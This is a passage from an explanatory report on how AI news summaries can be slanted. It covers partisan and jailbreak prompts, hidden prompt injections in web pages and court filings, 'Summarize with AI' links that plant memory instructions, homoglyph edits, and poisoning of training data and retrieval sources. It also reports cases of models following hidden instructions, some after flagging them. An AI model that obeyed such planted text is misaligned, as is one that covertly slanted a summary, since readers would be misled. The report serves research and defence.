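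The test of the Out-of-Context Summarizer's classifier resembles the easier of these two conditions, since its test sentences came from outlets it had trained on. The size of the drop may not carry over, because Baly and colleagues classified whole articles into three groups. But two-way classifiers also do worse on unfamiliar texts. Volf and Simko (2025), in *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts*, trained BERT on one collection of left- and right-leaning texts at a time. Its average F1 score was 86.1 on texts from the same collection and 49.2 on other collections, where random guessing would score around 50. A model with extra training on political news scored 62.8 on the unfamiliar texts. Training on many collections at once also narrowed the gap but did not close it.

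Removing a few giveaway words probably would not fix the problem. Verma studied a popular fake-news dataset in which all the real articles come from one news agency and all the fake ones from other publishers. TF-IDF classifiers separated the two groups almost perfectly. After Verma deleted the classifier's 1,000 most important words, its F1 score was still 0.926, because the differences in style were spread over so much of the vocabulary. The same approach did little better than chance on a separate set of short political claims. Verma studied truth rather than ideology, but the same design flaw exists whenever each label has its own set of publishers.

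The tool may still be able to slant a summary. It only has to rank the sentences of a single article, not judge each one's absolute leaning, and a weak signal may be enough for that. Its user can also produce several versions with different values of x, read them and post the one he likes. A classifier that often fails is still useful to someone who checks its output, although he could perhaps pick the sentences himself in a few minutes. The tool's main advantage is speed, and its accuracy on unfamiliar outlets matters a good deal when it is used on a large scale without a human check.

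### Whether the two versions really differ

Jachim and colleagues also compared the tone of the summaries with that of the originals. They used LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a program that counts words from ready-made lists, such as those for positive and negative emotions. The liberal and conservative summaries differed little for The Hill, but both were more negative than the original for BuzzFeed.

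The BuzzFeed result is weak evidence of political control, since the tone moved in the same direction whichever side the tool favoured. Perhaps the sentences with the article's most frequent words were also the grimmest. The audit of AI browsers found that summaries can also become more negative without an attacker. The small difference for The Hill does not show that the tool failed, since two summaries can favour opposite sides in equally mild language.

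The tool makes a better test easy, because setting x to 0 produces a summary by the same method without the political score. Researchers could show readers the three versions of an article without labels and ask which party would be happiest with each. If readers could not tell the liberal version from the x = 0 version, the political score would be changing which sentences are selected without changing the slant. Jachim and colleagues did not test the summaries on readers, so their only evidence that the summaries are partisan is the printed examples, which a sceptic could attribute to a favourable choice of articles.

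The tool is also dated, because language models now write partisan summaries on request, without a classifier or training sentences. Selection still has the advantage over rewriting that the attacker can truthfully claim he changed nothing.

### Why fact-checking misses selective summaries

A fact-checker, human or automatic, usually splits a text into separate claims and looks for evidence on each one. The right-leaning Marlow summary would pass this check, because the council did vote 5–4, the tax does rise by 3 percent, and Hale did say what the summary quotes. The slant lies in the combination of these claims, so checking them one at a time misses it.

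*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) argues that missing context is a problem in this kind of checking only if adding it would change the verdict from true to false, or the reverse. That is sensible for a system that gives verdicts, but it doesn't count leaving the $4 million for schools out of the sentence about property tax as an error, because adding it would not change whether the sentence is true.

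*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, treats this as a limit of those methods. A claim can be logically sound and still mislead, because readers infer more from it than it strictly supports. Formal methods do much better with arithmetic. The survey describes a system for checking financial claims that accepted none of 600 incorrect ones, while the systems compared with it accepted between 6 and 92. A checker that accurate would catch an attacker who changed the tax rise from 3 to 5 percent, but it would accept both Marlow summaries.

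Automatic scores for the faithfulness of summaries are also poor at detecting misleading selection. Zhang and colleagues asked annotators to mark summaries that misled for reasons other than broken references or connections, such as selecting biased information. Two annotators agreed on this for 79 of the 1,600 summaries, or 4.9%. One of these, about a steak-eating contest, could leave readers thinking that a group of football players and wrestlers had won. The researchers checked whether five existing scores, including ROUGE, were worse for the misleading summaries. The strongest correlation between a score and the annotators' judgments was 0.11. For FactCC, a program that checks whether the source supports each sentence, the correlation was zero.

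Zhang and colleagues' own measure compares the average sentiment of the summary with that of the article. Its correlation of 0.14 was slightly better but still far too weak to rely on. It would also fail to distinguish the two BuzzFeed versions, because both had become more negative.

People don't agree well on which selections are misleading either. At least one annotator marked 149 summaries as misleading, but in nearly half of these cases the other annotator disagreed, even after checking again with the first one's answer in view. These summaries were mostly not deliberately slanted, and deliberate slant may be easier to spot. But a platform that removed selectively misleading summaries would have to defend many decisions on which two careful readers disagree.

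### Comparing the summary with the article

A better check is to compare the summary with the full article to see what it leaves out. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) tested open language models on news previews that mislead by omission, and found that the models often failed to compare the preview with its full context. Its remedy is to train a model on the difference between what a reader would conclude from the preview and from the full story. The model then makes small edits to the headline to bring those conclusions closer.

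The task is even harder without the context. *RCMN* (2026), a study of misleading public messages, found that models could often work out how readers would probably interpret a message and what its author intended. They were much less reliable at identifying how the message misled, particularly when it did so by omitting information. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) compares a text with related material and tries to write out the fact that appears to be missing. For the right-leaning Marlow summary, such a system might produce "the budget also adds $4 million for schools".

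Every summary omits most of its article, so a detector that flagged every omission would be useless. Designing one to flag only the omissions that matter requires a judgment about what is politically important.

Because the summary copies its sentences from the article, a website could show the original with those sentences underlined, as Zhang and colleagues did for their annotators, so that readers can see which parts the summary skipped. This simple defence only helps readers who open the article, and a troll posting on social media has no reason to offer it.

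If a news digest used this scoring, an auditor could look for a pattern across many articles. A small x might change only one sentence in every few summaries, and each change would look like a reasonable editorial choice, but over thousands of articles the changes would keep favouring the same side. An auditor with access to the program could rerun it with x set to 0 and count how many of the changes had helped each party. Without access, the auditor would have to build a neutral selector and compare the digest with its output, which is weaker evidence because two neutral selectors can also disagree.

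## Instructions that make a model summarize for one side

Someone who wants a language model to write slanted summaries can tell it which side to take. They can put the instruction in the prompt if they run the digest or are making summaries to post. Someone who controls only a web page or a link has to hide the instruction there and rely on someone else's model to follow it. Open instructions worked on most of the models researchers tested, but hidden ones worked much less often. Surveys of the web have found that hidden instructions are mostly pranks, commercial promotion and attempts to keep AI systems away.

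### Asking openly for one side's view

Asking a model for one side's view can be legitimate. In *Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives*, Deas and McKeown (2025) wanted models to summarize what the left and the right each think about an issue, so that readers would see opinions they don't share. Their dataset, PoliSum, covers 907 issues with about ten passages each. It comes from The Flip Side, a publication that prints passages by commentators from both sides of a controversy, with a short summary of each side's view. The model gets the passages mixed together and unlabeled, and has to write one summary for each side.

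Six political science students rated how well summaries written by three models and by people captured each side's view. GPT-4o did best and scored higher than the human writers on all five measures. For example, it scored 3.2 against 2.9 for stating the side's stance correctly, and 2.9 against 1.8 for giving reasons that the passages support. However, the human summaries were half as long, which left less room for reasons.

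Some of the weaker models (T5, Flan-T5 and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model) drew about equally on both sides' passages, whichever side they were asked to summarize. The larger models could tell the two sides apart, which a model must do before it can favour one on request. All 11 models also drew most heavily on the first passage. An operator might therefore give one side a small advantage by putting its articles first, without mentioning politics in the prompt.

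The summaries in PoliSum attribute each opinion with phrases such as "The left argues". An operator who cut those phrases would turn the same sentences into slanted summaries. Deas and McKeown warn that someone could misuse their data to make models favour one perspective.

Deas and McKeown also found that an automatic consistency check can favor one side. AlignScore, which rates from 0 to 100 how consistent a summary is with its source, gave 0.8 to a summary of the left's view of Attorney General William Barr's testimony and 94.4 to a summary of the right's view. They saw no noticeable factual errors in either. For most models, the right-leaning summaries scored significantly higher. An operator who discarded low-scoring summaries could unintentionally publish more of one side's views.

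### How far nine models lean on request

Vijay and colleagues had already measured default summaries by comparing them with Democratic and Republican ones. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) measured how reliably models produce such summaries. They gave nine models 1,000 news articles, split equally among those labelled left, centre and right, and asked for four summaries of each: faithful, centrist, left-leaning and right-leaning. Gemini 3 Pro then labelled every summary left, centre or right. The table shows how often the label matched the requested side.

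| Model | Left-leaning on request | Right-leaning on request |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95.3% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 60.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.5% | 61.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.4% | 52.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.9% | 32.4% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 72.4% | 17.0% |
| Three other small open models | 11.8–24.9% | 6.8–9.9% |

When a model failed to produce the requested slant, its summary was nearly always centrist. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models cautious about politics and that Grok 4 has looser guardrails than the others, but they did not test this explanation. The smallest percentages may not reflect any effect of the prompts, since a third of the articles were already labelled left and another third right.

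According to the judge, Gemini 3 Pro, every model was better at leaning left than right. The models may be worse at writing right-leaning summaries, or Gemini 3 Pro may be worse at recognising them, and results from one judge can't show which. In a separate test on 12,000 articles, Gemini 3 Pro and the other commercial models also labelled too many articles as centrist. The judge could easily have done the same with mildly slanted summaries, so the table may understate how far the models slanted their output.

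The differences between models matter less to an operator than they seem to, because the operator can choose the model. Someone who wants right-leaning summaries can use Grok 4 instead of Ministral and rewrite the prompt until they like the results. Kennedy and colleagues, by contrast, used one fixed prompt for each side.

### What partisan prompts did to speeches in Congress

In *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Panchagnula, Coburn and colleagues (2026) tested both partisan prompts and ways to resist them. They automatically transcribed 100 videos of congressional floor proceedings from C-SPAN, a US public affairs broadcaster. The videos averaged just under eight minutes, and the transcripts averaged 1,147 words. Five open models, each with at most 14 billion parameters, then summarized each transcript in about 100 words.

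Each model worked from a neutral, a liberal and a conservative prompt. The liberal prompt contained phrases such as "marginalized communities", and the conservative one phrases such as "traditional American values". A larger model, Qwen3-32B, graded the summaries from 1 to 5 on how much they covered, whether they stuck to the facts in the transcript, how well they read and how politically neutral they were. These are the neutrality scores, where 5 means unbiased and 1 means extremely biased:

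| Model | Neutral prompt | Partisan prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 4.66 | 1.20 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.60 | 1.66 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.64 | 2.46 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 3.85 | 1.56 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 4.47 | 1.70 |
| Average | 4.24 | 1.72 |

Panchagnula and colleagues give the average under partisan prompts as 2.14 in their text, but the five scores in their table average 1.72. It is unclear where the higher figure comes from, though the drop is large with either average.

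To find out whether a larger model would resist better, they compared Llama 3 8B with Llama 3.1 70B:

| Model and prompt | Facts | Coverage | Neutrality | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, neutral | 4.87 | 4.01 | 4.66 | 4.01 |
| 8B, liberal | 1.93 | 2.06 | 1.11 | 1.83 |
| 8B, conservative | 1.87 | 2.12 | 1.29 | 1.91 |
| 70B, neutral | 4.90 | 4.00 | 4.40 | 4.10 |
| 70B, liberal | 2.70 | 2.70 | 1.30 | 2.70 |
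| 70B, conservative | 2.20 | 2.90 | 2.00 | 2.70 |

Panchagnula and colleagues conclude that bias does not depend on model size, but they tested only two models, which is weak evidence, and the larger one did somewhat better on every measure under partisan prompts. The larger model's scores are all exact tenths, as they would be if the judge had graded only ten summaries per prompt. Kennedy and colleagues' results suggest that size plays a different role, since the large commercial models mostly followed partisan prompts more reliably than the small open ones.

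The other three scores fell too, though mostly by less. For the 8B model, neutrality dropped by about 3.5 points, the score for facts by about 3, and coverage and coherence by about 2 each. These summaries lacked the accuracy and readability that make a slanted summary dangerous. Either the prompts produced crude propaganda, or the judge disliked the slant and marked the summaries down on everything. A careful operator would probably write a subtler prompt, such as one that doesn't mention politics and tells the model to lead with what each decision costs taxpayers. That would often produce something like the right-leaning summary of the Marlow vote, and the instruction would look like an ordinary editorial policy.

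The neutrality score also doesn't measure which side a summary favours. A strongly liberal summary would score 1 even if the prompt had asked for a conservative one. Kennedy and colleagues provide better evidence that models lean the way the prompt tells them to.

### A more forceful prompt

Panchagnula and colleagues also tried a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get a model to ignore its restrictions. They worded it as an emergency command that cancelled earlier instructions, and used it to demand a heavily biased summary. Safety training led the models to sidestep the request in only about 7% of 1,200 prompts. The researchers explain that safety filters cover many kinds of harmful content but not political slant.

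A low refusal rate is not necessarily a fault. A model that refused every request for a conservative summary would be useless for Deas and McKeown's purpose, and a request usually doesn't show whether the person making it will label the result honestly. But at refusal rates this low, an operator can expect the model to refuse few requests for one-sided summaries.

The jailbreak produced less biased summaries than the plain partisan prompts, with an average neutrality of 2.47 compared with 1.72. It worked almost completely on Ministral (1.00) and Gemma (1.14), but Phi-4-mini and Qwen3.5 still scored 3.95 and 3.59. The dramatic wording may have made some models more cautious. A polite request with well-chosen vocabulary seems to be at least as effective at slanting a summary.

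### Three repairs

The easiest fix is to add reasoning steps to the prompt. The model first has to set aside any ideology in the request. It then identifies the policy under debate, lists the arguments for and against it, plans a neutral opening and states that it will summarize both sides neutrally. With these steps, average neutrality under the partisan prompts rose from 1.72 to 4.16, close to the 4.24 of the neutral prompt. Ministral recovered least, reaching only 3.20.

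The second repair, direct preference optimization (DPO), changes the model itself. The training data consist of prompts paired with a preferred summary and a rejected one, here a neutral summary and a slanted one. Training compares how probable each summary is under the new model with how probable it was under the original:

r = β × ln(new probability / old probability)

The loss, which training tries to make small, depends on the difference between the two values of r:

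loss = −ln σ(r of preferred − r of rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Before training, the new model is the same as the old one, so both values of r are 0 and the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. Suppose training doubles the probability of the neutral summary and halves that of the slanted one. With β = 0.1, the value Panchagnula and colleagues used, r is 0.069 for the neutral summary and −0.069 for the slanted one, and the loss falls to 0.626. Further changes in the same direction lower the loss by less and less. A larger β makes the loss level off sooner, which keeps the new model closer to the old one.

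After this training, the models averaged 3.98 under partisan prompts with no protective text. Four of the five scored at least 4.08, but Qwen3.5 scored only 3.08, compared with 4.47 under the neutral prompt. Swapping the preferred and rejected summaries would instead train the models to produce slanted summaries.

The researchers designed their third repair, recursive self-correction, to counter the jailbreak. The model writes a draft, audits it for loaded language, partisan framing and signs of pandering to the user, then rewrites it using the audit and the original transcript. The researchers also tried a version that added the reasoning steps to the first turn.

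| Repair | Attack | Average before | Average after | Lowest model after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning steps | Partisan prompts | 1.72 | 4.16 | 3.20 |
| Preference training | Partisan prompts | 1.72 | 3.98 | 3.08 |
| Self-correction | Jailbreak | 2.47 | 4.49 | 4.34 |
| Self-correction with reasoning steps | Jailbreak | 3.47 | 4.56 | 4.49 |

Panchagnula and colleagues describe their main result as a rise from 2.14 to 4.56, but the first number comes from the partisan prompts and the second from the jailbreak. In a like-for-like comparison, self-correction raised the figure from 2.47 to 4.49, or from 3.47 to 4.56 when the reasoning steps had already improved the draft. This is still a large improvement, and the results were consistent across the five models.

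The corrected summaries even scored higher than those from the neutral prompt. This could be because an audit removes slant a model adds by default, or because models produce the kind of text that a model judge rates highly. No people rated the summaries, and the researchers leave a survey of human experts to future work.

The bigger limitation is that the attacker has to write the prompt. A reader who asks for a conservative summary and gets one has not really been attacked. The operator of a digest could mislead readers this way, but he would have no reason to install the repairs. They are more useful to an honest operator whose users or sources try to override his instructions, but the results may not apply to instructions inside a source. Self-correction shows the model the transcript again during the rewrite, and the transcripts in this test contained no planted instructions. If an attacker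 had put one there, the model would have read it a second time while making the repair.

### Why a model can take a page's text for an order

A digest that summarizes a web page usually joins its system prompt, the request and the text of the page into one input. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) describes this input as one undifferentiated sequence of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. Nothing in the sequence reliably separates the developer's instructions from the material to summarize. The digest can add a label such as "the article starts here", but the label is just more tokens. The model has learned to follow instructions and has to infer from wording and context which ones to follow.

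Human readers may never see the instruction. Browsers don't display comments in a page's code or descriptions meant for search engines, and the page's author can hide other text by making it transparent or moving it off the screen. A program that passes the page to a model may include all of this text.

The hidden text need not contain an explicit instruction to override anything. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, November 2026) described a small test using an algebra quiz with five visible problems and a sixth that only software could read. The AI assistants Claude and Codex both solved all six problems, even though they recognised that something was odd about the document. This is a single harmless test, but it suggests that hidden text can change a task by looking like part of it.

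### Testing hidden instructions on summaries

Verma and Yadav (2025), in *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, built about 280 web pages, half clean and half with a hidden instruction. The pages imitated blogs, news articles, product listings and other common types of page. Two models, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 9B, received the full code and the visible text of each page and wrote a one-paragraph summary. The researchers checked by hand whether the hidden instruction had affected the summary.

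It had done so for 41 of 140 pages with Llama 4 Scout (29.3%) and 22 of 140 with Gemma (15.7%). The hiding place made a large difference:

| Hiding place | Llama 4 Scout | Gemma 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Page description for search engines | 17 | 6 |
| Comment in the code | 12 | 7 |
| Transparent text | 10 | 9 |
| Hidden script | 2 | 0 |

The other four hiding methods, including image descriptions and encoded text, never succeeded. Each page used one randomly chosen method, so some of the differences may come from how many pages used each method.

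Verma and Yadav also report that summaries of clean and injected pages had an average ROUGE-L of only about 0.3. This is weak evidence that the attack worked, because two summaries of the same clean page might differ about as much. The hand count is better evidence. However, the paper's worked example is an instruction to write like a pirate, which changes the summary's style but not its facts. An instruction to favour a party might work equally well, but Verma and Yadav did not measure political slant.

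Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, found much lower rates with instructions taken from real websites. They collected 100 of these instructions with their pages and had 13 models summarize every page in four formats. The models followed the hidden instruction in 81 of 5,200 attempts (1.6%). The rate was 4.2% for small models and 0.6% for two closed commercial models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini.

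Models also followed more of the instructions when they got the page as plain text (3.9%) than when they got its code (1.1%). Code often shows that a passage is invisible to readers, and converting the page to plain text removes that clue. Long pages of code also caused errors in 20.3% of attempts, so the rate for code is lower partly because models sometimes failed to produce a usable summary.

The commercial models explicitly pointed out the hidden instruction in 25.1% of their attempts. In six cases across the study, a model identified the instruction and still followed it.

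Verma and Yadav's rates of 29% and 16% may be higher than 1.6% because their models were older, their pages were simple, and they counted any influence on the summary as a success. Khodayari and colleagues counted cases in which the model followed the instruction instead of doing its task. Almost all of their instructions told the model to abandon its task, often to print random numbers or endless nonsense. An instruction to stress one side's arguments would still let the model summarize, so it might be harder to notice. The 1.6% rate may therefore not apply to political attacks, though no direct test shows that they would succeed more often.

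Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* reports a small June 2026 test of consumer assistants. The testers invented a brand of earbuds and wrote a critical review page about it, with an instruction to praise the product placed off-screen. They then gave the link to twelve assistants and asked what a buyer should know. Server records showed that nine opened the page, and one of those, Mistral, obeyed the instruction. It accurately summarized the complaints but then called the earbuds the best available, so a careful reader would have noticed something wrong. Claude, Grok and Kimi warned the user about the manipulation.

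Eleven of the assistants had only one run each, and the instruction was deliberately obvious. A subtler one might fool more of them. Four assistants repeated as fact an unsupported complaint about the battery that appeared in the visible text, without any instruction to do so.

These results can also become outdated quickly as companies improve their defences and attackers adapt. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem that can be solved once and left alone. For now, an attacker who can write the model's prompt has a much better chance of success than one who can only plant a page for the model to read.

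### What people hide on the web

Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses and some additional sources, and confirmed 15,387 instructions to AI systems, about 87% of them invisible to human readers. More than half were meant to disrupt the system that read them. Others told AI companies not to use the content, or were meant to expose automated visitors. About 1,500 were meant to improve somebody's reputation, for example by demanding a positive review or telling the model to cite the page as the authority on its subject.

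None of the categories was political. But the search relied on 3,963 known phrases, mostly variations on commands to ignore earlier instructions. It would miss a politely worded request to present a candidate's tax plan favourably, and it worked poorly in languages other than English. The researchers treat their count as a lower bound.

Google ran a similar search and reported in April 2026 that most of the instructions it found were pranks, search engine promotion, attempts to keep AI systems away or guidance for summaries. A few tried to steal data or delete files. The number of malicious instructions grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The search left out most social media, where much political material circulates.

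The guidance for summaries is probably the closest to a political use. Some site owners asked AI systems to add relevant context when summarizing their pages, and Google considers its example of such a request benign. A campaign could make the same kind of request about its opponent's record and might sincerely consider that context relevant.

In August 2026, *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) reported that a litigant had hidden text in a court document telling any AI model to side with them. Techdirt recalled that the Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel had warned a year earlier that invisible instructions could bias a summary of a legal brief. A court filing resembles political news in that two sides compete over how a neutral party describes their arguments, and each supplies some of the documents.

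### "Summarize with AI" buttons

An attacker can also put the instruction in a link. Many AI assistants accept web addresses that contain a prompt, so clicking one opens the assistant with the prompt filled in. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were putting such links behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". The prompts requested a summary of the page but also included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

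The prompt arrives where the user normally types, so it looks to the assistant like the user's own request. An instruction inside a web page, by contrast, works only if the assistant mistakes the page's text for an order. If the assistant stores the prompt's instruction in its memory, the instruction can affect later conversations unrelated to the page, even if the summary the user asked for is entirely fair.

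Microsoft's researchers reviewed links in 60 days of email traffic and found over 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. All the companies were real businesses promoting themselves. Free tools made the buttons easy to add. The researchers did not measure how often the instructions worked. They say the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that they could no longer reproduce several earlier cases in Microsoft's Copilot.

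Microsoft describes a hypothetical political version. An assistant that has stored one outlet as the most reliable news source could keep using that outlet's headlines and framing while the user believes he is getting a balanced overview. The outlet's prompt would not have to mention politics. A partisan news site that only wanted more visitors could use the same wording as the companies Microsoft found, and its readers' later news summaries might lean toward its politics as a side effect. Because Microsoft was looking for promotional prompts, such a site could easily be mistaken for another business advertising itself.

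## Editing an article or planting documents for the summarizer to read

The writer of an article or web page can influence a summary without giving the model hidden instructions, either by editing the text so that a particular fact is less likely to reach the summary or by planting one-sided documents among the sources a digest draws on. Both methods have worked in experiments, mostly on older or smaller models. The experiments with edited articles did not measure political slant, but those with planted documents came closer by measuring whether a model's answers to controversial questions moved towards one side.

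### How a small edit can remove the opening sentence

Lead bias is the tendency of summarizers to favour the opening sentences of a text. Reporters usually put the most important facts first, so a model trained on news articles and their summaries learns to rely on the opening. A system that summarizes several articles together may also favour the one it reads first.

A publisher can use lead bias through ordinary editing. A right-leaning paper could open its story about the Marlow budget with the 3 percent tax rise, and a left-leaning paper with the rescued libraries. A summarizer with a strong lead bias would keep each paper's emphasis in its summary.

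An attacker can also use lead bias to choose which words to tamper with. Thota and Nilizadeh (2024), in *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions*, tried to make summarizers leave out the lead sentence of the first article in a set. Their hypothetical attacker plants false stories and wants a fact-checking service's summaries to omit them so that nobody debunks them. The attacker does not need access to the model's internals.

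They tested three models built for summarizing and similar tasks (BART, T5 and Pegasus) and three chatbots of the time. The texts were groups of news articles on the same event and groups of scientific papers. The 11 kinds of edit ranged from typing errors in important words to moving the whole first article to the end. This table shows the percentage of news summaries that left out the lead sentence after some of these edits:

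| Edit | BART | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| Letters deleted | 83 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Words replaced with synonyms | 64 | 13 | 10 | 11 |
| Sentence paraphrased | 86 | 17 | 12 | 24 |
| Words replaced with look-alikes | 84 | 63 | 35 | 67 |
| Sentence moved to the end of the article | 80 | 71 | 65 | 84 |
| Article moved to the end of the set | 89 | 78 | 81 | 88 |

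Almost any edit worked on BART, and T5 and Pegasus did little better. The chatbots handled typing errors and synonyms well but did much worse with homoglyphs, which are characters from another alphabet that look the same as the originals. A human reader sees no change, but the model receives an unfamiliar word. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) gives an example from an article about solar technology. After someone replaced one letter of "silicon" with a Cyrillic homoglyph, the summary lost the whole lead sentence, including the 40% gain in efficiency.

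A partisan publisher could use look-alike letters to make summarizers less likely to repeat a fact that human readers can still see. His article could open with the $4 million for schools, with one letter swapped for a look-alike. If anyone accused him of hiding the money, he could point to his first sentence. A digest's operator could defeat this by converting look-alike letters to ordinary ones before summarizing.

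The figures for look-alikes may be too high. Thota and Nilizadeh counted a sentence as missing if the summary did not contain its edited version. If their check depended on exact wording, it would also count a sentence as missing when the summary kept the fact but corrected the spelling. The last two rows of the table are mainly evidence of lead bias. A publisher can move a sentence within its own article, but normally only the operator of a digest decides which article the model reads first.

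The edits also made the summaries worse overall. Edits that used look-alike words lowered BART's ROUGE-1 score on news from 0.33 to 0.15. An attacker who wants a summary to seem competently written would need edits with a subtler effect.

### Changing one word

*Improving the Robustness of Summarization Systems with Dual Augmentation* (Chen, Long and colleagues, 2023) introduces SummAttacker, a tool for testing summarizers. It looks for the word that most influences a summary and replaces it with one that fits the sentence but pushes the model away from the correct summary. Changing one word in short news items, or 5% of the text in longer ones, clearly lowered the ROUGE scores of all four existing systems tested.

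In one political example, an article said that President Obama was asking voters to support his government's economic policies. When "party" replaced "government", BART wrote that he was urging voters to back "gop" policies, meaning those of his Republican opponents. The researchers found that "party" appeared with "gop" six times as often as "government" did, so the model had probably relied on that word association.

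This is a factual error that many American readers would notice. The tool searches for edits that damage the summary in any way, not for edits that help Republicans. The example shows that a small edit can change which party a summary mentions, but not that an attacker can reliably choose the party.

### Picking the training examples that matter most

Thota and Nilizadeh's other attack alters a summarizer's training examples. An attacker who can make only a limited number of changes wants to use them on the examples that affect the model most. He could find these by removing one example at a time, retraining the model and comparing the results, but with 2,000 examples he would have to retrain it 2,000 times.

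An influence function estimates the same effect without retraining. It combines how strongly an example pulls on the model's parameters with how easily those parameters move. The usual formula for the effect of a training example on the model's error on a test text is

influence = −(pull of the test text) × (curvature)⁻¹ × (pull of the training example)

The pull is the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the error changes as the parameters change. The curvature (the Hessian matrix) describes how quickly the gradient changes. Suppose a model had one parameter and a curvature of 3. An example with a pull of 6 would have an effect proportional to 6/3 = 2, and one with a pull of 2 would have an effect proportional to 2/3, so the attacker would alter the first. Real models have millions of parameters or more, so Thota and Nilizadeh used an approximation that needs less memory.

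They replaced the summaries of the most influential examples with versions whose sentiment GPT-3.5 had reversed. They then trained models on the altered data and checked whether the new summaries reversed the sentiment of their sources. When they chose the examples using BART and trained a T5 model on the altered data, 23% of its news summaries were reversed with a tenth of the data poisoned, 80% with a fifth and 94% with half. For scientific papers, the figures were 9%, 58% and 86%. The poisoned models also began copying sentences from the source instead of writing new ones.

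Adding toxic language to the training summaries worked less well. In the same test on news, adding it to a tenth of the data reversed 5% of summaries, and adding it to half reversed 78%.

The attacker needs a lot of control over the training data. Poisoning a fifth of it meant changing 400 of 2,000 summaries, which is realistic for someone who publishes a small training set but not for someone who can insert only a few examples. The main results include no comparison with poisoning randomly chosen examples, so it is unclear how much the influence functions helped.

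Reversing sentiment does not by itself favour a party either, because a model that reversed everything would turn praise of Democrats into criticism and criticism of them into praise. To produce a consistent slant, the attacker would have to make the reversal depend on who the article is about.

### What would connect these edits to politics

These experiments measured missing sentences, summary quality, sentiment and toxic language, but not ideology. To test for political slant, researchers could take articles whose lead sentence helps one party, disguise a word in that sentence, and have readers or a classifier judge which side the summaries favour before and after the edit. They would also have to test sentences that help the other party, because if both edits moved the summaries toward the same party, the attacker would not be controlling the slant.

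Some evidence suggests that the order of articles affects a summary. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (Ma, 2025) used 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, one supporting abortion rights, one opposing them and one neutral. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarized each set in all six possible orders, with instructions to represent every side fairly. The summaries were closer in meaning, as measured by BERTScore, to whichever article came first.

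The effect was modest. Coming first raised an article's score by about 0.02 to 0.04, and position explained about 7% of the variation for the supporting and neutral articles and 4% for the opposing ones. Position had no significant effect on two other measures, shared wording and factual support. A higher score also doesn't show that the summary took the article's side, because the score measures resemblance.

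Deas and McKeown had found a similar preference for the first passage, but *When Bigger Isn't Better* found little effect in political news summaries. Putting the left, centre or right article first typically changed ROUGE-1 by less than 0.02, though ROUGE could easily miss a change in slant. Newer models may also be less affected by position. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that position matters more for models with fewer than 32 billion parameters and hardly at all when models reason at length before answering, though that study did not focus on summaries.

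A summarizer that favours text in certain places can also end up favouring a political side. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) tested five models on parliamentary debates and found that all of them under-represented speakers in the middle when they summarized a debate in one go. If one party's speakers mostly came in the middle, the summary would favour its opponents. Summarizing the debate in parts and then combining the results fixed this position bias. Separately, most of the models covered speakers from left-of-centre parties more fully.

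### Getting a planted document into the summary

Many digests and AI search tools use retrieval-augmented generation, so their summaries depend on the documents they fetch. An attacker who plants a document must get the system to select it and then sway the text the model writes from it.

A component called the retriever chooses which documents go to the model. It turns the user's question and every document into lists of numbers, then scores each document against the question by multiplying the corresponding numbers in the two lists and adding up the results. It selects the documents with the highest scores, often only three or five.

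Suppose each list has two numbers and the question's list is (0.6, 0.8). A balanced article at (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.70, and a partisan one at (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62. If the partisan author adds a sentence that closely matches the question, and this moves the article to (0.7, 0.5), its score rises to 0.42 + 0.40 = 0.82. It now ranks above the balanced article, although its argument has not changed. Website owners have long used similar methods to rank higher in search results.

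The model may still mention other views if it knows them or finds them in the other documents. But if all the selected documents support one side, even a faithful summary will be one-sided. *Epistemic Bias Injection* (2025) notes that this manipulation needs no obvious falsehoods, so checking each claim would not expose it.

Three related studies tested such attacks. In each, the attacker could query the system and add or edit a few documents, but could not see or change the retriever, the model or its instructions.

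| | FlippedRAG | Topic-FlipRAG | DiscourseFlip |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker targets | One question per topic | A set of similar questions | A wide network of related questions |
| Topics | 30 | More than 80 | 40, of which 11 are political |
| Documents he alters or adds per topic | 3 to 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Documents the model reads per question | 3 | 3 | 5 |

In *FlippedRAG*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) started with documents that already argued for the desired side. They got the system to reveal which passages it had retrieved, and trained a stand-in retriever to imitate its preferences. They then used the stand-in to generate a short text at the top of each document that made the document seem more relevant. In an informal trial in March 2025, ChatGPT also reproduced the text of pages it had found, which shows that a public service could reveal its sources. The researchers did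 not test the full attack on ChatGPT.

In *Topic-FlipRAG*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to make the same documents work for many questions about a topic. They used a language model to add points that people were likely to ask about, while limiting how much of the text could change. They again used a stand-in retriever to help produce a short addition.

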